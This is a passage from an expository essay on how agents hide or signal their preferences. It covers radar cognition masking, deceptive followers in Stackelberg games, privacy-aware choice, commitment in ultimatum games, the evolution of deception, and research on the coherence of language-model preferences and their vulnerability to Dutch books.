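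The radar can protect itself by choosing slightly worse responses that push its true function toward the edge of the set. If βₖ* is the best response in round *k*, the 2021 version of the method is:

minimize Σ ‖βₖ − βₖ*‖² such that *u* passes the test by a margin of less than ε.

The sum adds the squared distances between the radar's actual and best responses over all rounds. A smaller ε means more masking and worse performance. At ε = 0 the true function lies on the edge of the set, and at a large enough ε the radar changes nothing. *Meta-Cognition* (2022) also defines ε as the margin, although the 2021 paper describes a larger ε as more masking when it discusses its simulation.

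That simulation had 50 rounds and two components of motion, with the target's maneuvers drawn at random. Pattanayak and colleagues tried two utility functions, the sum of the two precisions and the sum of their squares. With both, stronger masking required larger departures from the best responses. For the same ε, the departures were about a tenth as large with the sum of squares.

The comparison is weak evidence about which radar is easier to disguise. Under both functions, the radar puts its whole budget into whichever component uses less of it per unit in that round, so the unmasked responses are identical and the target couldn't have told the functions apart even without the disguise. The size of ε also depends on the units of utility. Multiplying every utility by ten would make the radar's margin ten times as large without changing its behavior.

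Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, avoid the problem with units by setting the new margin as a fraction of the old one:

minimize Σ [*u*(βₖ*) − *u*(βₖ)] such that αₖ · βₖ ≤ 1 in every round and new margin ≤ (1 − η) × old margin.

The radar now minimizes its lost utility directly. At η = 0 the radar changes nothing, and at η = 1 it removes the margin completely. (The paper's commentary swaps these two cases, but its formula matches the description here, as does Krishnamurthy's 2025 explanation of the same formula.) The margin constraint makes the problem hard to solve exactly, so a standard solver may find only a local minimum.

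The main finding of the 2022 paper is that the radar can largely hide its strategy by giving up a little performance. Carla's shopping shows why this is plausible. Suppose her true utility is *tea* × *coffee*, and she masks it by changing both baskets equally. Her margin in dollars is the extra cost of the other day's basket.

| Masking | Monday's basket | Tuesday's basket | Margin | Utility per day | Loss |
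|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 tea, 3 coffee | 3 tea, 6 coffee | $3.00 | 18 | – |
| Half | 5 tea, 3.5 coffee | 3.5 tea, 5 coffee | $1.50 | 17.5 | 2.8% |
| Full | 4 tea, 4 coffee | 4 tea, 4 coffee | $0 | 16 | 11.1% |

Halving the margin costs only a quarter as much as removing it, because small departures from a best choice cost very little.

### Noise and hidden budgets

A real target would measure the radar's responses with some error, so even a perfect maximizer's measured responses might fail the test. The target can allow for this by calculating the smallest adjustment that would make the data pass. If that adjustment is larger than noise would usually explain, the target concludes that the radar isn't maximizing anything. It can set the threshold so that it wrongly dismisses a radar whose actual responses pass the test no more than, say, 5 percent of the time. Against such a target,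 the 2022 radar looks for responses that make a wrong dismissal as likely as possible, within a limit on lost performance.

Sometimes the target knows what the radar is maximizing and wants to learn its budget. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) have the radar hide its budget by deliberately violating it. In their simulation of 100 rounds with six kinds of signal, the necessary violation grew as η increased from 0.05 to 0.95.

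All these methods require the radar to know which test the target is using. The radar must also choose its responses to a whole batch of maneuvers together, so it needs to know all the maneuvers before it gives its first response.

Masking also hides less than it may seem to. Pattanayak and colleagues' constraint applies only to the radar's true utility function, though they describe full masking as leaving no utility function that fits the radar's responses. When Carla buys four packets of each drink on both days, her choices still fit a shopper who always uses tea and coffee in equal amounts. Masking makes her preferences less transparent, but it doesn't make her next purchase harder to predict. If Monday's prices return on Wednesday, anyone who has watched her for two days would guess that she will buy four of each, and they will be right if she is still masking.

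This matters for the radar because the target benefits from predicting its responses. The simulations in the 2021 paper and in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measured how far the radar departed from its best responses or its budget. They didn't include jamming, so they can't show how much damage the mask prevents.

### A target that knows about the mask

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry assume throughout that the target doesn't know about the masking. Both the 2021 paper and *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggest studying a target that does know as future work. In the longer 2022 paper, they consider treating the problem as a leader-follower game with the target as leader, but put this off, partly because such a game may not have a single equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. Krishnamurthy's 2025 treatment still assumes the target doesn't know.

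In Carla's case, the answer depends on how much she masks. An observer who sees her half-masked baskets and knows that she has halved her margin can double the $1.50 gap to $3 and work out that she would otherwise have bought six packets of one drink and three of the other. She has then given up 2.8 percent of her utility without hiding her preferences. Full masking still works, because shoppers who would otherwise have bought different baskets all buy four of each drink, so the observer can't tell them apart. This is pooling, as in the ratchet effect. Partial masking can also work if the observer doesn't know η, so the radar's designers have a reason to keep its policy secret as well as its goal.

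### A follower who feigns other payoffs

A disguised agent can look consistent. In the previous section's game, the leader plays Up and Down half the time each, the follower replies with Right, and they average 2.5 and 0.5 respectively. To choose this strategy, the leader has to know the follower's payoffs. Suppose she has to learn them by trying various commitments and watching how he replies.

If he always replies with Left, she will conclude that Left is always better for him. Her best commitment is then Up. His payoff rises from 0.5 to 1, and hers falls from 2.5 to 1.

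He can also gain with a lie that hurts her much less. Right is really worth 1 to him when she plays Down, but he can behave as though it were worth 0.01. She then has to play Down slightly more than 99 percent of the time to get him to play Right. He averages about 0.99 and she averages about 2.01. He gets a better offer by seeming hard to please, like the buyers who refuse a good price to hide how much they would pay.

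Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, worked out how much a follower can achieve in this way. The leader can always commit to a strategy that guarantees her a minimum payoff, whatever the follower does. In this game, Up guarantees her 1. They prove that the follower can bring about any combination of the leader's odds and his own reply that gives her at least this minimum, but none that gives her less. To find his best lie, he works out which odds would be best for him with each possible reply, while still giving her the minimum, and picks the best result. He can then calculate, in polynomial time, false payoffs that produce this result, so the work doesn't grow exponentially as the game gets larger.

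The follower can gain a lot by disguising what he wants. One of their examples amounts to dividing a dollar, where the leader proposes the split and the follower has a fallback if he rejects it. If the fallback is worth one cent and the leader knows it, she keeps 99 cents, but she keeps only one cent if he behaves as though it were worth 99.

These results depend on several assumptions that favor the follower. He must know the leader's payoffs, while she knows only what he shows her of his. He can feign any payoffs, he does so for as long as they interact, and she takes them at face value. The basic result also assumes that if several outcomes are equally good for her, he can count on one that favors him. Birmpas and colleagues show that this last assumption is unnecessary if he gives up an arbitrarily small part of his gain.

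His replies also have to be consistent with some set of payoffs. The simplest threat is to give the leader the worst possible reply unless she plays exactly the odds he wants. But suppose he replied with Right only when she played Down between 50 and 60 percent of the time. Right's advantage over Left changes at a steady rate as she plays Down more often, so it can't switch from negative to positive and back. She could therefore tell that no payoffs fit his replies. Birmpas and colleagues prove that he doesn't need such threats, because he can achieve anything they could by acting on some table of false payoffs.

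### What the leader can do about it

A leader who suspects a disguise can choose her policy to account for it. Gan and colleagues consider a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and faces one of two equally likely types of poacher. Type A gains 3 from poaching in area 1 if it is unguarded and 1/3 from area 2, while type B gains 1 from either. Both types lose 1 if she catches them. The ranger loses 1 if the poacher succeeds and gains about 1 if she catches him.

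If she knew which type she faced, she would guard area 1 three quarters of the time against A and half the time against B. She would average 0.5 against A and 0 against B, and A would average 0. But if she has to learn the type from his behavior, A can act like B. She then guards each area half the time, A attacks area 1 and averages 1, and her average against him falls to 0.

The ranger can stop this by guarding area 1 very slightly more than half the time when the poacher acts like B. A real B then prefers to attack area 2. To keep imitating B, A would have to attack area 2 as well, where he loses a third of a unit on average, so he does better to behave honestly and get nothing. Against a real B, the ranger loses only 0.005 by guarding this way.

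The leader in the game with Up and Down can protect herself by ignoring what she seems to learn and announcing that she will play the even mix however the follower behaves. An ordinary follower then earns 0.5 whether he pretends to prefer Left or is honest. But she gets only 0.5 from each follower who really does prefer Left, when she could have had 1. If these followers make up a fifth of the total, she averages 2.1, compared with 1 if she believes everyone who appears to prefer Left. If they make up four fifths, she would do better to reward honesty by playing Down against followers who admit to liking Right and Up against the rest. An ordinary follower then gets 1 whether or not he pretends, so he has no reason to, and she averages 1.2.

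Such policies require the leader to know which types of follower exist and how common each is, whereas Birmpas and colleagues let the follower pretend to have any payoffs he likes. Gan and colleagues prove that even when the leader knows the possible types, finding her best policy, or one reasonably close to it, is computationally hard in general. The problem becomes manageable if there are only a few types, or if she chooses at random among several responses to each apparent type and insists on a policy under which no type gains by lying.

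Being deceived can even help the leader. In Gan and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower pretends to value mutual cooperation more than he does. The leader then feels safe committing to cooperate, and each loses 1 instead of 2. The follower has to keep cooperating to maintain the pretence, although he would gain by betraying her once.

### Apparent inconsistency and false consistency

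The radar tries to keep its observer unsure of its goals, while the follower tries to convince the leader that he has different ones. If the leader checked the follower's replies for contradictions, she would find none, because he behaves exactly as someone maximizing different payoffs would. So passing a coherence test is no evidence that the observer has found an agent's real goals.

The radar gives up some performance for as long as it disguises its goals, but some deceivers sacrifice less. The follower who pretends to prefer Left gives something up only while the leader is still experimenting. Once she has settled on Up, Left really is his best reply, so he loses nothing by choosing it. The same is true of the poacher who imitates type B. Both can do this only because their opponents change their behavior in response to what they learn. Carla faces fixed prices, so no disguise gets her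 a better deal on tea.

The radar and the follower can both still choose coherently among whole policies, like the leader who plays Down half the time.

### What choices reveal when people value privacy

Some people want to conceal their preferences even when nobody can profit from them. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) gives the example of Alice, who prefers political blog *a* to blogs *b* and *c* but knows that a company or government agency is recording what she reads. She may read *b* because she would rather have the observer believe that *b* is her favorite. She is still rational, but each of her options is now a blog together with the comparisons she reveals by reading it.

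Cummings and colleagues make two assumptions that seem to limit what Alice can do. She always prefers to reveal less, and she ranks the blogs in the same order whenever choosing any of them would reveal the same thing. They prove that any pattern of choices is still compatible with any ranking of the blogs, so the observer learns nothing about her real tastes, even if he designs the menus himself.

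The assumption about revealing less does little to constrain which blog Alice picks. Whichever of three blogs she picks, she reveals that she likes it better than each of the other two. Picking another blog would reveal a different pair of comparisons. Neither pair contains the other, so a preference for revealing less never favors one blog over another on the same menu. The assumption also lets her mind some revelations more than others, and this can explain any choice. The trader with cyclic preferences could likewise say that each $1 fee bought her some privacy from the dealer. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not be very useful, since they fit any behavior.

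They therefore propose a stricter model, in which each blog has a fixed value and Alice incurs a fixed penalty for every comparison she reveals. An observer can test this model. For example, it rules out an Alice who picks *a* over *b* from the menus {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *d*}, but picks *b* from {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}. Choosing *a* from both menus brings the same total value and penalties in the first pair as in the second, and the same is true of *b*, so she can't prefer *a* in one pair and *b* in the other.

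The same distinction applies to a target that knows a radar is masking. If the target knows exactly how the radar trades performance for secrecy, as in the half-masked shopping, it may be able to infer the radar's goal. If it knows only that the radar values secrecy, almost any response could be part of the disguise. Cummings and colleagues suggest that those who collect such data prefer not to discuss it partly because people's choices are most informative when they don't know they are being watched.

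## People and populations that gain by being known to refuse

The radar and the poacher gained by withholding information from an opponent, but someone facing a threat may gain by making sure the opponent knows exactly how he will respond. The philosopher Derek Parfit took his best-known example of this from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber tells a man that he will start killing the man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. The blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) quotes the passage from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in which the man then tells the robber: "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, the man asks him to go on. The robber can no longer get the safe open by hurting anyone.

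Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, explains why a sane man would take the drug. Opening the safe wouldn't protect the family, because the robber might still kill them all to lower his chance of capture. Once the man has taken the drug, threats are useless and he can't call the police, so the robber has less to fear from him as a witness and every reason to leave quickly.

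The drug works only if the robber can tell the man has taken it. Parfit supposes that it produces a characteristic look in the eyes, or that the robber watches him drink it. If the man took it secretly and looked normal, the robber would go ahead with his threats, expecting them to work.

### Whether the mad acts are rational

While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks it was rational to take the drug but that these acts are irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier thought the acts were rational too, because he held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in the person's interest to have. He wanted to show that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit the person who made it. People refuse to make agreements with anyone they expect to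 cheat, so a trustworthy person can make beneficial agreements that a cheat misses.

Gauthier points out that the man's crazy behavior helps him because it convinces the robber. Parfit answers by changing the story so that the robber already knows what the drug does and has seen the man take it. Burning the manuscripts then destroys them for no benefit. Gauthier's view still implies that burning them is rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

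They had a similar disagreement about nuclear deterrence. David Lewis argued that intending to retaliate could be rational, because the intention might prevent an attack, even though retaliating after an attack could still be irrational. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that the policy doesn't require the actions. In the robbery example, the man needs to be mad when the robber looks at him, and burning the manuscripts is a side effect of the madness.

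Gauthier also argued that people do better if they accept his view of rationality than if they accept the standard one, on which a rational act is the one that best serves the agent's interests. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard view is true, Gauthier's conflicting view is false, and if the standard view is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe.

Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* is close to Gauthier's position. It holds that someone who has settled on the best plan can rationally carry it out, even at a step where a different act would now serve her better. This view is easier to accept for promises than for the drug, because a man who burns his manuscripts isn't carrying out any part of a plan.

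The robber responds to what the man is going to do, regardless of who is right about the word "rational". Judged by what the man wants, his choices under the drug are incoherent, and they protect him from a robber who would have exploited a coherent father. But he didn't need to be incoherent, because a man known never to give in to threats, and who left his manuscripts alone, would have been just as safe from the robber's demands.

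### Refusing a dollar

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the sum is $10, offers are in whole dollars, and nearly everyone in the population accepts anything above zero. A proposer who wants as much money as possible offers a stranger $1 and keeps $9.

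Suppose one responder refuses anything less than $5. A proposer who knows this offers her $5, since he would otherwise get nothing. A proposer who doesn't know it offers $1, and she refuses. If proposers recognize her with probability *r*, she averages 5*r* dollars, compared with $1 for a responder who accepts everything. She therefore earns more by refusing when *r* is above 0.2.

Her policy is as predictable as that of the fish that always turns away from a disturbance, but she benefits when her opponent knows it. At *r* = 1 she earns $5 every time, and at *r* = 0 she earns nothing. She is in the same position as the buyer who visibly couldn't pay more than a cent. The responder who accepts everything is also transparent, but she loses $4 a round if she could have become known as a refuser.

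The refuser may care about more than dollars, so turning down $1 can be rational even though it loses her money. Suppose she values an outcome at the number of dollars she receives, minus 2.5 for every dollar by which the other player ends up ahead of her. Accepting $4 would leave him $2 ahead, so it is worth 4 − 5 = −1 to her, less than the 0 she gets by refusing. Accepting $5 is worth 5. One fixed utility function explains all her choices, so she is coherent in the sense this comparison requires.

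This utility function also predicts that she will accept an offer of $1 if the proposer keeps his share either way. Accepting is then worth 1 − 2.5 × 8 = −19 to her, and refusing is worth −2.5 × 9 = −22.5. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports an experiment that compared the two games while recording responders' brain activity and facial muscles. People refused least when refusing left the proposer's money untouched, and the results fit explanations based on preferences better than explanations in which emotion overrides self-interest.

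Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2009, however, that some people do refuse in that situation. They might value turning down an insult, whatever happens to the person who made it. That preference is coherent too. A responder who took $3 on Monday and refused $4 on Tuesday, when the offers were otherwise identical, would be better evidence of incoherence.

### How refusal could evolve

The ultimatum calculation leaves open how anyone comes to have the refuser's preferences. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what economists now call the *indirect evolutionary approach*, in which people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. A taste for revenge spreads if people who have it end up with more money, food or children. The pleasure of revenge is not counted as a payoff. Güth and Yaari assumed that players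 recognize each other's preferences, so *r* = 1.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) show in *What to maximize if you must* that unusual preferences can also help outside bargaining. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's real payoffs, some distortion helps the player because of how opponents respond to it. They present this as an argument against the idea that evolution produces people who maximize their real payoffs.

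Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied how the ability to observe other people's preferences affects which populations are stable. In their model, individuals meet at random to play a game and can have any preferences over its outcomes. If everyone can observe everyone else's preferences, a stable population must play efficiently, maximizing the players' total material payoff. If nobody can, a stable population must play an equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, as if each player were maximizing their own. An unusual preference then has no effect on opponents and only leads its owner to make worse choices.

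They also studied cases where players observe each other's preferences only some of the time. Their conclusion about efficiency largely holds when observation is almost perfect. Even a tiny chance of observing preferences can destabilize an inefficient equilibrium that would otherwise be stable.

A few refusers can spread in small groups without anyone recognizing them. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, doubt that players usually know an opponent's type, so they assume that proposers know only how many refusers are in the group. Each member plays every other member twice, once in each role, and a proposer can offer either an equal split or a very small amount.

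If six people split $10 in pairs, with proposers offering $1 and everyone accepting, each person makes five proposals and receives five, earning 5 × $9 + 5 × $1 = $50. If one of them becomes a refuser, she turns down five offers and earns $45. Each of the other five loses the $9 he would have kept from his proposal to her and earns $41. She earns less than before but more than anyone else in the group, so refusers spread if the more successful types grow faster. Once roughly half the group would refuse, proposers do better by offering everyone $5. Refusing then costs nothing because nobody makes low offers.

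This works only in groups of fewer than ten. At ten, a lone refuser and the accepters each earn $81, and in larger groups she earns less than they do. In general, if the sum to be divided is 2 and the small offer is ε, the group must have fewer than 2/ε members. Huck and Oechssler prove that if groups always split before they reach this size and mutations are very rare, proposers almost always make fair offers in the long run, however large the whole population is. If groups can grow larger, some may end up making fair offers while others consist entirely of people who accept anything.

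These models assume that everyone maximizes some utility function, so they partly presuppose an answer to the question of coherence. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, call this an artificial restriction. Agents in such models always play an equilibrium given their preferences, and dropping that assumption can undo the finding that evolution favors preferences about other people's payoffs. In the ultimatum game, a player who followed the rule "refuse anything below $5", with no preferences behind it, would earn exactly what the coherent refuser earns. Selection can therefore favor refusing without favoring a utility function under which refusing is optimal.

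### Mimics

Bluffing is cheaper than refusing. Suppose proposers recognize refusers by some sign, such as a hard stare, and notice it with probability *r*. A mimic has the stare but accepts anything. She gets $5 when the proposer notices the sign and $1 when he doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4*r*. While the sign still convinces proposers, the three kinds of responder earn:

| Responder | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
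|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything, without the sign | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Refuses less than $5, with the sign | $0.50 | $1.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Accepts anything, with the sign | $1.40 | $1.80 | $3.00 | $5.00 |

The mimic earns 1 − *r* more than the refuser, so mimics will spread unless the sign costs them at least that much more to produce. As they spread, the sign becomes less reliable evidence that someone will refuse. A proposer who sees it can offer $5 and keep $5, or offer $1 and keep $9 if the responder is a mimic. He prefers to offer $5 only if more than four ninths of the people with the sign are refusers. Below that share he offers everyone $1, which the refusers reject, so they get nothing.

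Parfit likewise points out that the robber's victim would do better still if he only appeared to be insane, so the example works only if he can't fake it. Gauthier similarly had to assume that people are *translucent*, meaning that they can't always hide their intentions, because otherwise a cheat who seemed trustworthy would do best. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson object that economists can't simply assume translucency, because evolution also shapes the signals by which people read each other, and mimicry is common among animals.

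*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models the ability to deceive as evolving together with preferences. Each individual has a utility function and a level of sophistication. A higher level reduces fitness somewhat but gives the individual a chance of deceiving anyone at a lower level. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about the deceiver's next move. If no deception succeeds, both players see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences.

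They find that in nearly all games, only efficient play can be stable. They adapt Robson's *secret handshake* argument. Suppose a population plays inefficiently. A mutant could behave like everyone else toward the existing population but play efficiently with other mutants. It would do as well as everyone else against the existing population and better against other mutants, so it would spread.

Efficient play is not always stable, though, because a deceiver may profit from it. Heller and Mohlin compare two numbers. The *deviation gain* is the most a player could add to his payoff by departing from efficient play while the other player sticks to it. The *effective cost of deception* is the cost of a higher level divided by its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level, taking whichever level makes this ratio smallest. In games where players can punish each other by holding their payoffs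 down, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if

deviation gain < effective cost of deception.

Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The deviation gain, which is what a player gains by cheating a cooperator instead of cooperating, is 1. If becoming a deceiver lowers a player's payoff by 0.6 and deception works half the time, the effective cost is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2. This exceeds the deviation gain, so cooperation is stable. If becoming a deceiver lowers the payoff by only 0.4, the effective cost is 0.8 and deceivers can invade. No population is then stable, because only efficient play could have been.

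In the stable populations this test describes, everyone has the lowest level of sophistication and nobody deceives anyone. Opponents see each other's preferences because deception would do the deceiver more harm than good. Heller and Mohlin acknowledge that their results depend critically on what players observe when there is no deception. The results also don't distinguish a $1 offer from an equal split in the ultimatum game, because every accepted offer divides the same $10.

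Games of pure conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors, are an exception. One player's win is always the other's loss, so there is no efficient outcome to protect. Heller and Mohlin describe a stable population in which players with different levels of sophistication coexist. The more sophisticated players beat the less sophisticated ones, but the burden of their extra sophistication cancels out what they win.

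### Anger as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank proposed in the late 1980s that emotions act as signals that make commitments believable. Someone who predictably loses her temper over a bad offer will refuse it even when accepting would leave her better off. If others can see this in her, they treat her better, and she gains more from her temper than she loses.

van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014), in *Predictably Angry*, tested whether people can see it. In Tilburg they photographed 131 responders before telling them about the game. Proposers, who sat in another room, then chose between keeping €7 of €9 and offering €2, or keeping €4 and offering €5. Everyone accepted the €5. Of the 69 responders who were offered €2, 20 refused. In Amsterdam, 304 observers looked at pairs of these people, one who had refused and one who had accepted, and earned money for picking the refuser.

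Observers who saw photographs were right almost 55 percent of the time, which is reliably better than guessing. *Predictably angry*, the published version, describes this as 10 percent better than random guessing. Observers who saw short silent videos were right 51.7 percent of the time, which could have been luck. For the quarter of refusers who got angriest, observers were right about 60 percent of the time with either photographs or videos.

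These figures support Frank's claim that the signal exists, but it seems too weak to make refusing profitable. If observers recognized the refuser in a fraction *r* of pairs and guessed in the rest, they would be right in *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 of all pairs. An accuracy of 55 percent makes *r* about 0.1, half of what would make refusing worthwhile in the $10 game. In the experiment's own game, a refuser gives up €2 for a chance of €5, so *r* would have to exceed 0.4, but it was only about 0.2 even for the angriest refusers.

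The comparison is rough. The observers knew that exactly one person in each pair had refused, which a proposer facing a single stranger doesn't know. But neighbors who have watched someone argue for years probably predict her temper much better than a stranger can from a photograph with a neutral expression. Faces may also contain more information than the observers used. Always choosing the less symmetrical face would have picked the refuser in 69 percent of pairs, though with only 20 refusers, this pattern might not hold in another group.

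In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Lawrence Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker showed proposers a film clip of a responder along with a written demand. An angry face brought higher offers than a neutral one when the responder demanded 70 percent of the money, but the expression made no difference when the demand was for half, presumably because proposers already believed that demand. PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats making them seem more credible* reports that 870 people took part online, with $1 to divide.

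But van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that the responders in these clips were actors who never had to accept or refuse anything. The study therefore shows that feigned anger works, which supports the mimicry objection as much as it supports Frank. Another study they describe used photographs of real responders and found no visible signal that was both honest and effective. Trustworthy-looking responders got higher offers but were no more or less demanding than others. Dominant-looking responders would accept less than others, but proposers didn't notice.

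### When both sides refuse

A commitment to refuse helps only if the other side adapts to it. Suppose a fraction *c* of proposers never offer more than $1, even to a known refuser. A refuser gets $5 only when she meets an adaptable proposer who recognizes her, so refusing pays only if 5*r*(1 − *c*) > 1. If half of proposers are stubborn, *r* has to be above 0.4, compared with 0.2 when all of them adapt. If 80 percent are stubborn, refusing never pays. Shops with fixed prices would have the same effect as stubborn proposers. Gueth and Napel (2006) emphasize in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* that the preferences evolution favors depend on the whole mixture of situations people face, and the effect of stubborn proposers is one reason to expect this.

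Parfit gives an example in which both parties commit themselves. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One becomes disposed to carry out his threats, so that he can enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other becomes disposed to ignore threats, reasonably expecting this to deter the first from making any. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The second ignores the threat, the first carries it out, and both die.

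Gauthier once accepted that ignoring this threat would be rational, because acquiring the disposition had been a good bet. He later required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit replies that the disposition might have saved the man's life years ago. Its past benefits would outweigh its costs, so on Gauthier's revised view it would still be rational for him to die for a coconut. Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is beneficial. But trustworthiness is useful mainly while people are negotiating an agreement. Afterward, a person who could secretly break the agreement would do better without the disposition, so this version no longer shows that keeping promises is always rational.

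Selection can produce such clashes regularly. Suppose pairs of people have to divide $10, and each person either insists on $9 or adapts to the other. Two adapters take $5 each, an adapter who meets an insister takes the remaining $1, and two insisters get nothing. If a fraction *h* of the population insists, an insister averages 9(1 − *h*) and an adapter averages 5 − 4*h*. Insisting pays better until *h* reaches 0.8. At that point everyone averages $1.80, compared with $5 in a population of adapters, and 64 percent of meetings end with nothing for either side.

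The insisters are all perfectly transparent, and each profits from it against an adapter. Heller and Mohlin's secret handshake suggests a way out of the impasse. A new kind of insister that recognized its own kind and split the money evenly with them would earn more on average than the others and could spread. It would have to be hard to imitate, or ordinary insisters could pass as members and take $9.

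## Language models facing opponents that can model them

Someone who deals with a language model can study an exact copy of it beforehand, whereas a proposer in the ultimatum game has to judge a stranger's temper from her face. A *language model* is a program that writes text by giving each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then drawing one. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's *weights*, which are numbers set during training. All copies of a model have the same weights, so if a company uses one to haggle with a thousand suppliers, they all deal with the same model. A supplier can test the public version for as long as he likes. If the developer has released the weights, the supplier can also run the model himself and read its probabilities directly.

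The tentacled snake had a similar advantage, because the fish it hunted all shared a reflex. An opponent who has the model's weights still can't predict which output will be randomly drawn, and may not know what private instructions the company has added. But random drawing protects the model only if the probabilities are spread widely enough across possible outputs.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

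Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' stated preferences fit a utility function. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that a model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

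Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and larger models had fewer cycles in their preferences. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 percent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

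Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. This removes a bias toward the first option from the fitted utilities, but it can also hide a habit that an adversary could exploit. A model that always picks the first option looks indifferent in the pooled data, yet whoever writes the menu can get either answer by choosing which option to list first. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) similarly distinguish a model's coherence about economic content from its sensitivity to irrelevant features of a menu.

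The fitted utilities also treat any remaining inconsistency as random noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead finds patterns in the inconsistencies that such noise doesn't explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stay fixed.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave models the same choices while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they ranked 15 countries on six traits, Claude's choices differed significantly between tasks in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B's did in 15. In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes, the broad ordering of categories stayed the same, but the rate at which a model would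 exchange one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

An adversary who controls the task could in principle turn this into a money pump. Suppose a model values one unit of A at 2 units of B while writing news and at 5 while writing a video script. The adversary could buy A from the model for slightly more than 2 units of B in the first setting and sell it back for slightly less than 5 in the second, keeping almost 3 units each time. This would work even if the model's preferences were perfectly consistent within each setting. However, nobody could trade the outcomes in the experiment, and one could argue that A in a news article and A in a video script are different options.

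It is also unclear how much these rankings affect what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The utilities predicted 94 percent of choices not used in the fit. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt just urged the model to do well, they preferred the resulting work 77 percent of the time.

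A seller can use knowledge of a buyer's willingness to pay because the buyer acts on it when she buys. Someone who knows one of these rankings can predict the model's answers to more questions of the same kind, but apparently can't get better work from the model by offering it something it ranks highly.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

An expected-utility maximizer also needs consistent degrees of belief. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. They then calculated how much someone could be sure of winning by betting at those odds.

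In one example, a model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 40 and 38.33 percent, but gave the combined range 81.67 percent. An adversary could buy a $1 ticket on each range for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a $1 ticket on the combined range for 81.67 cents. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel and he keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. Like the dealer with three items, he doesn't need to know how the model arrived at its answers.

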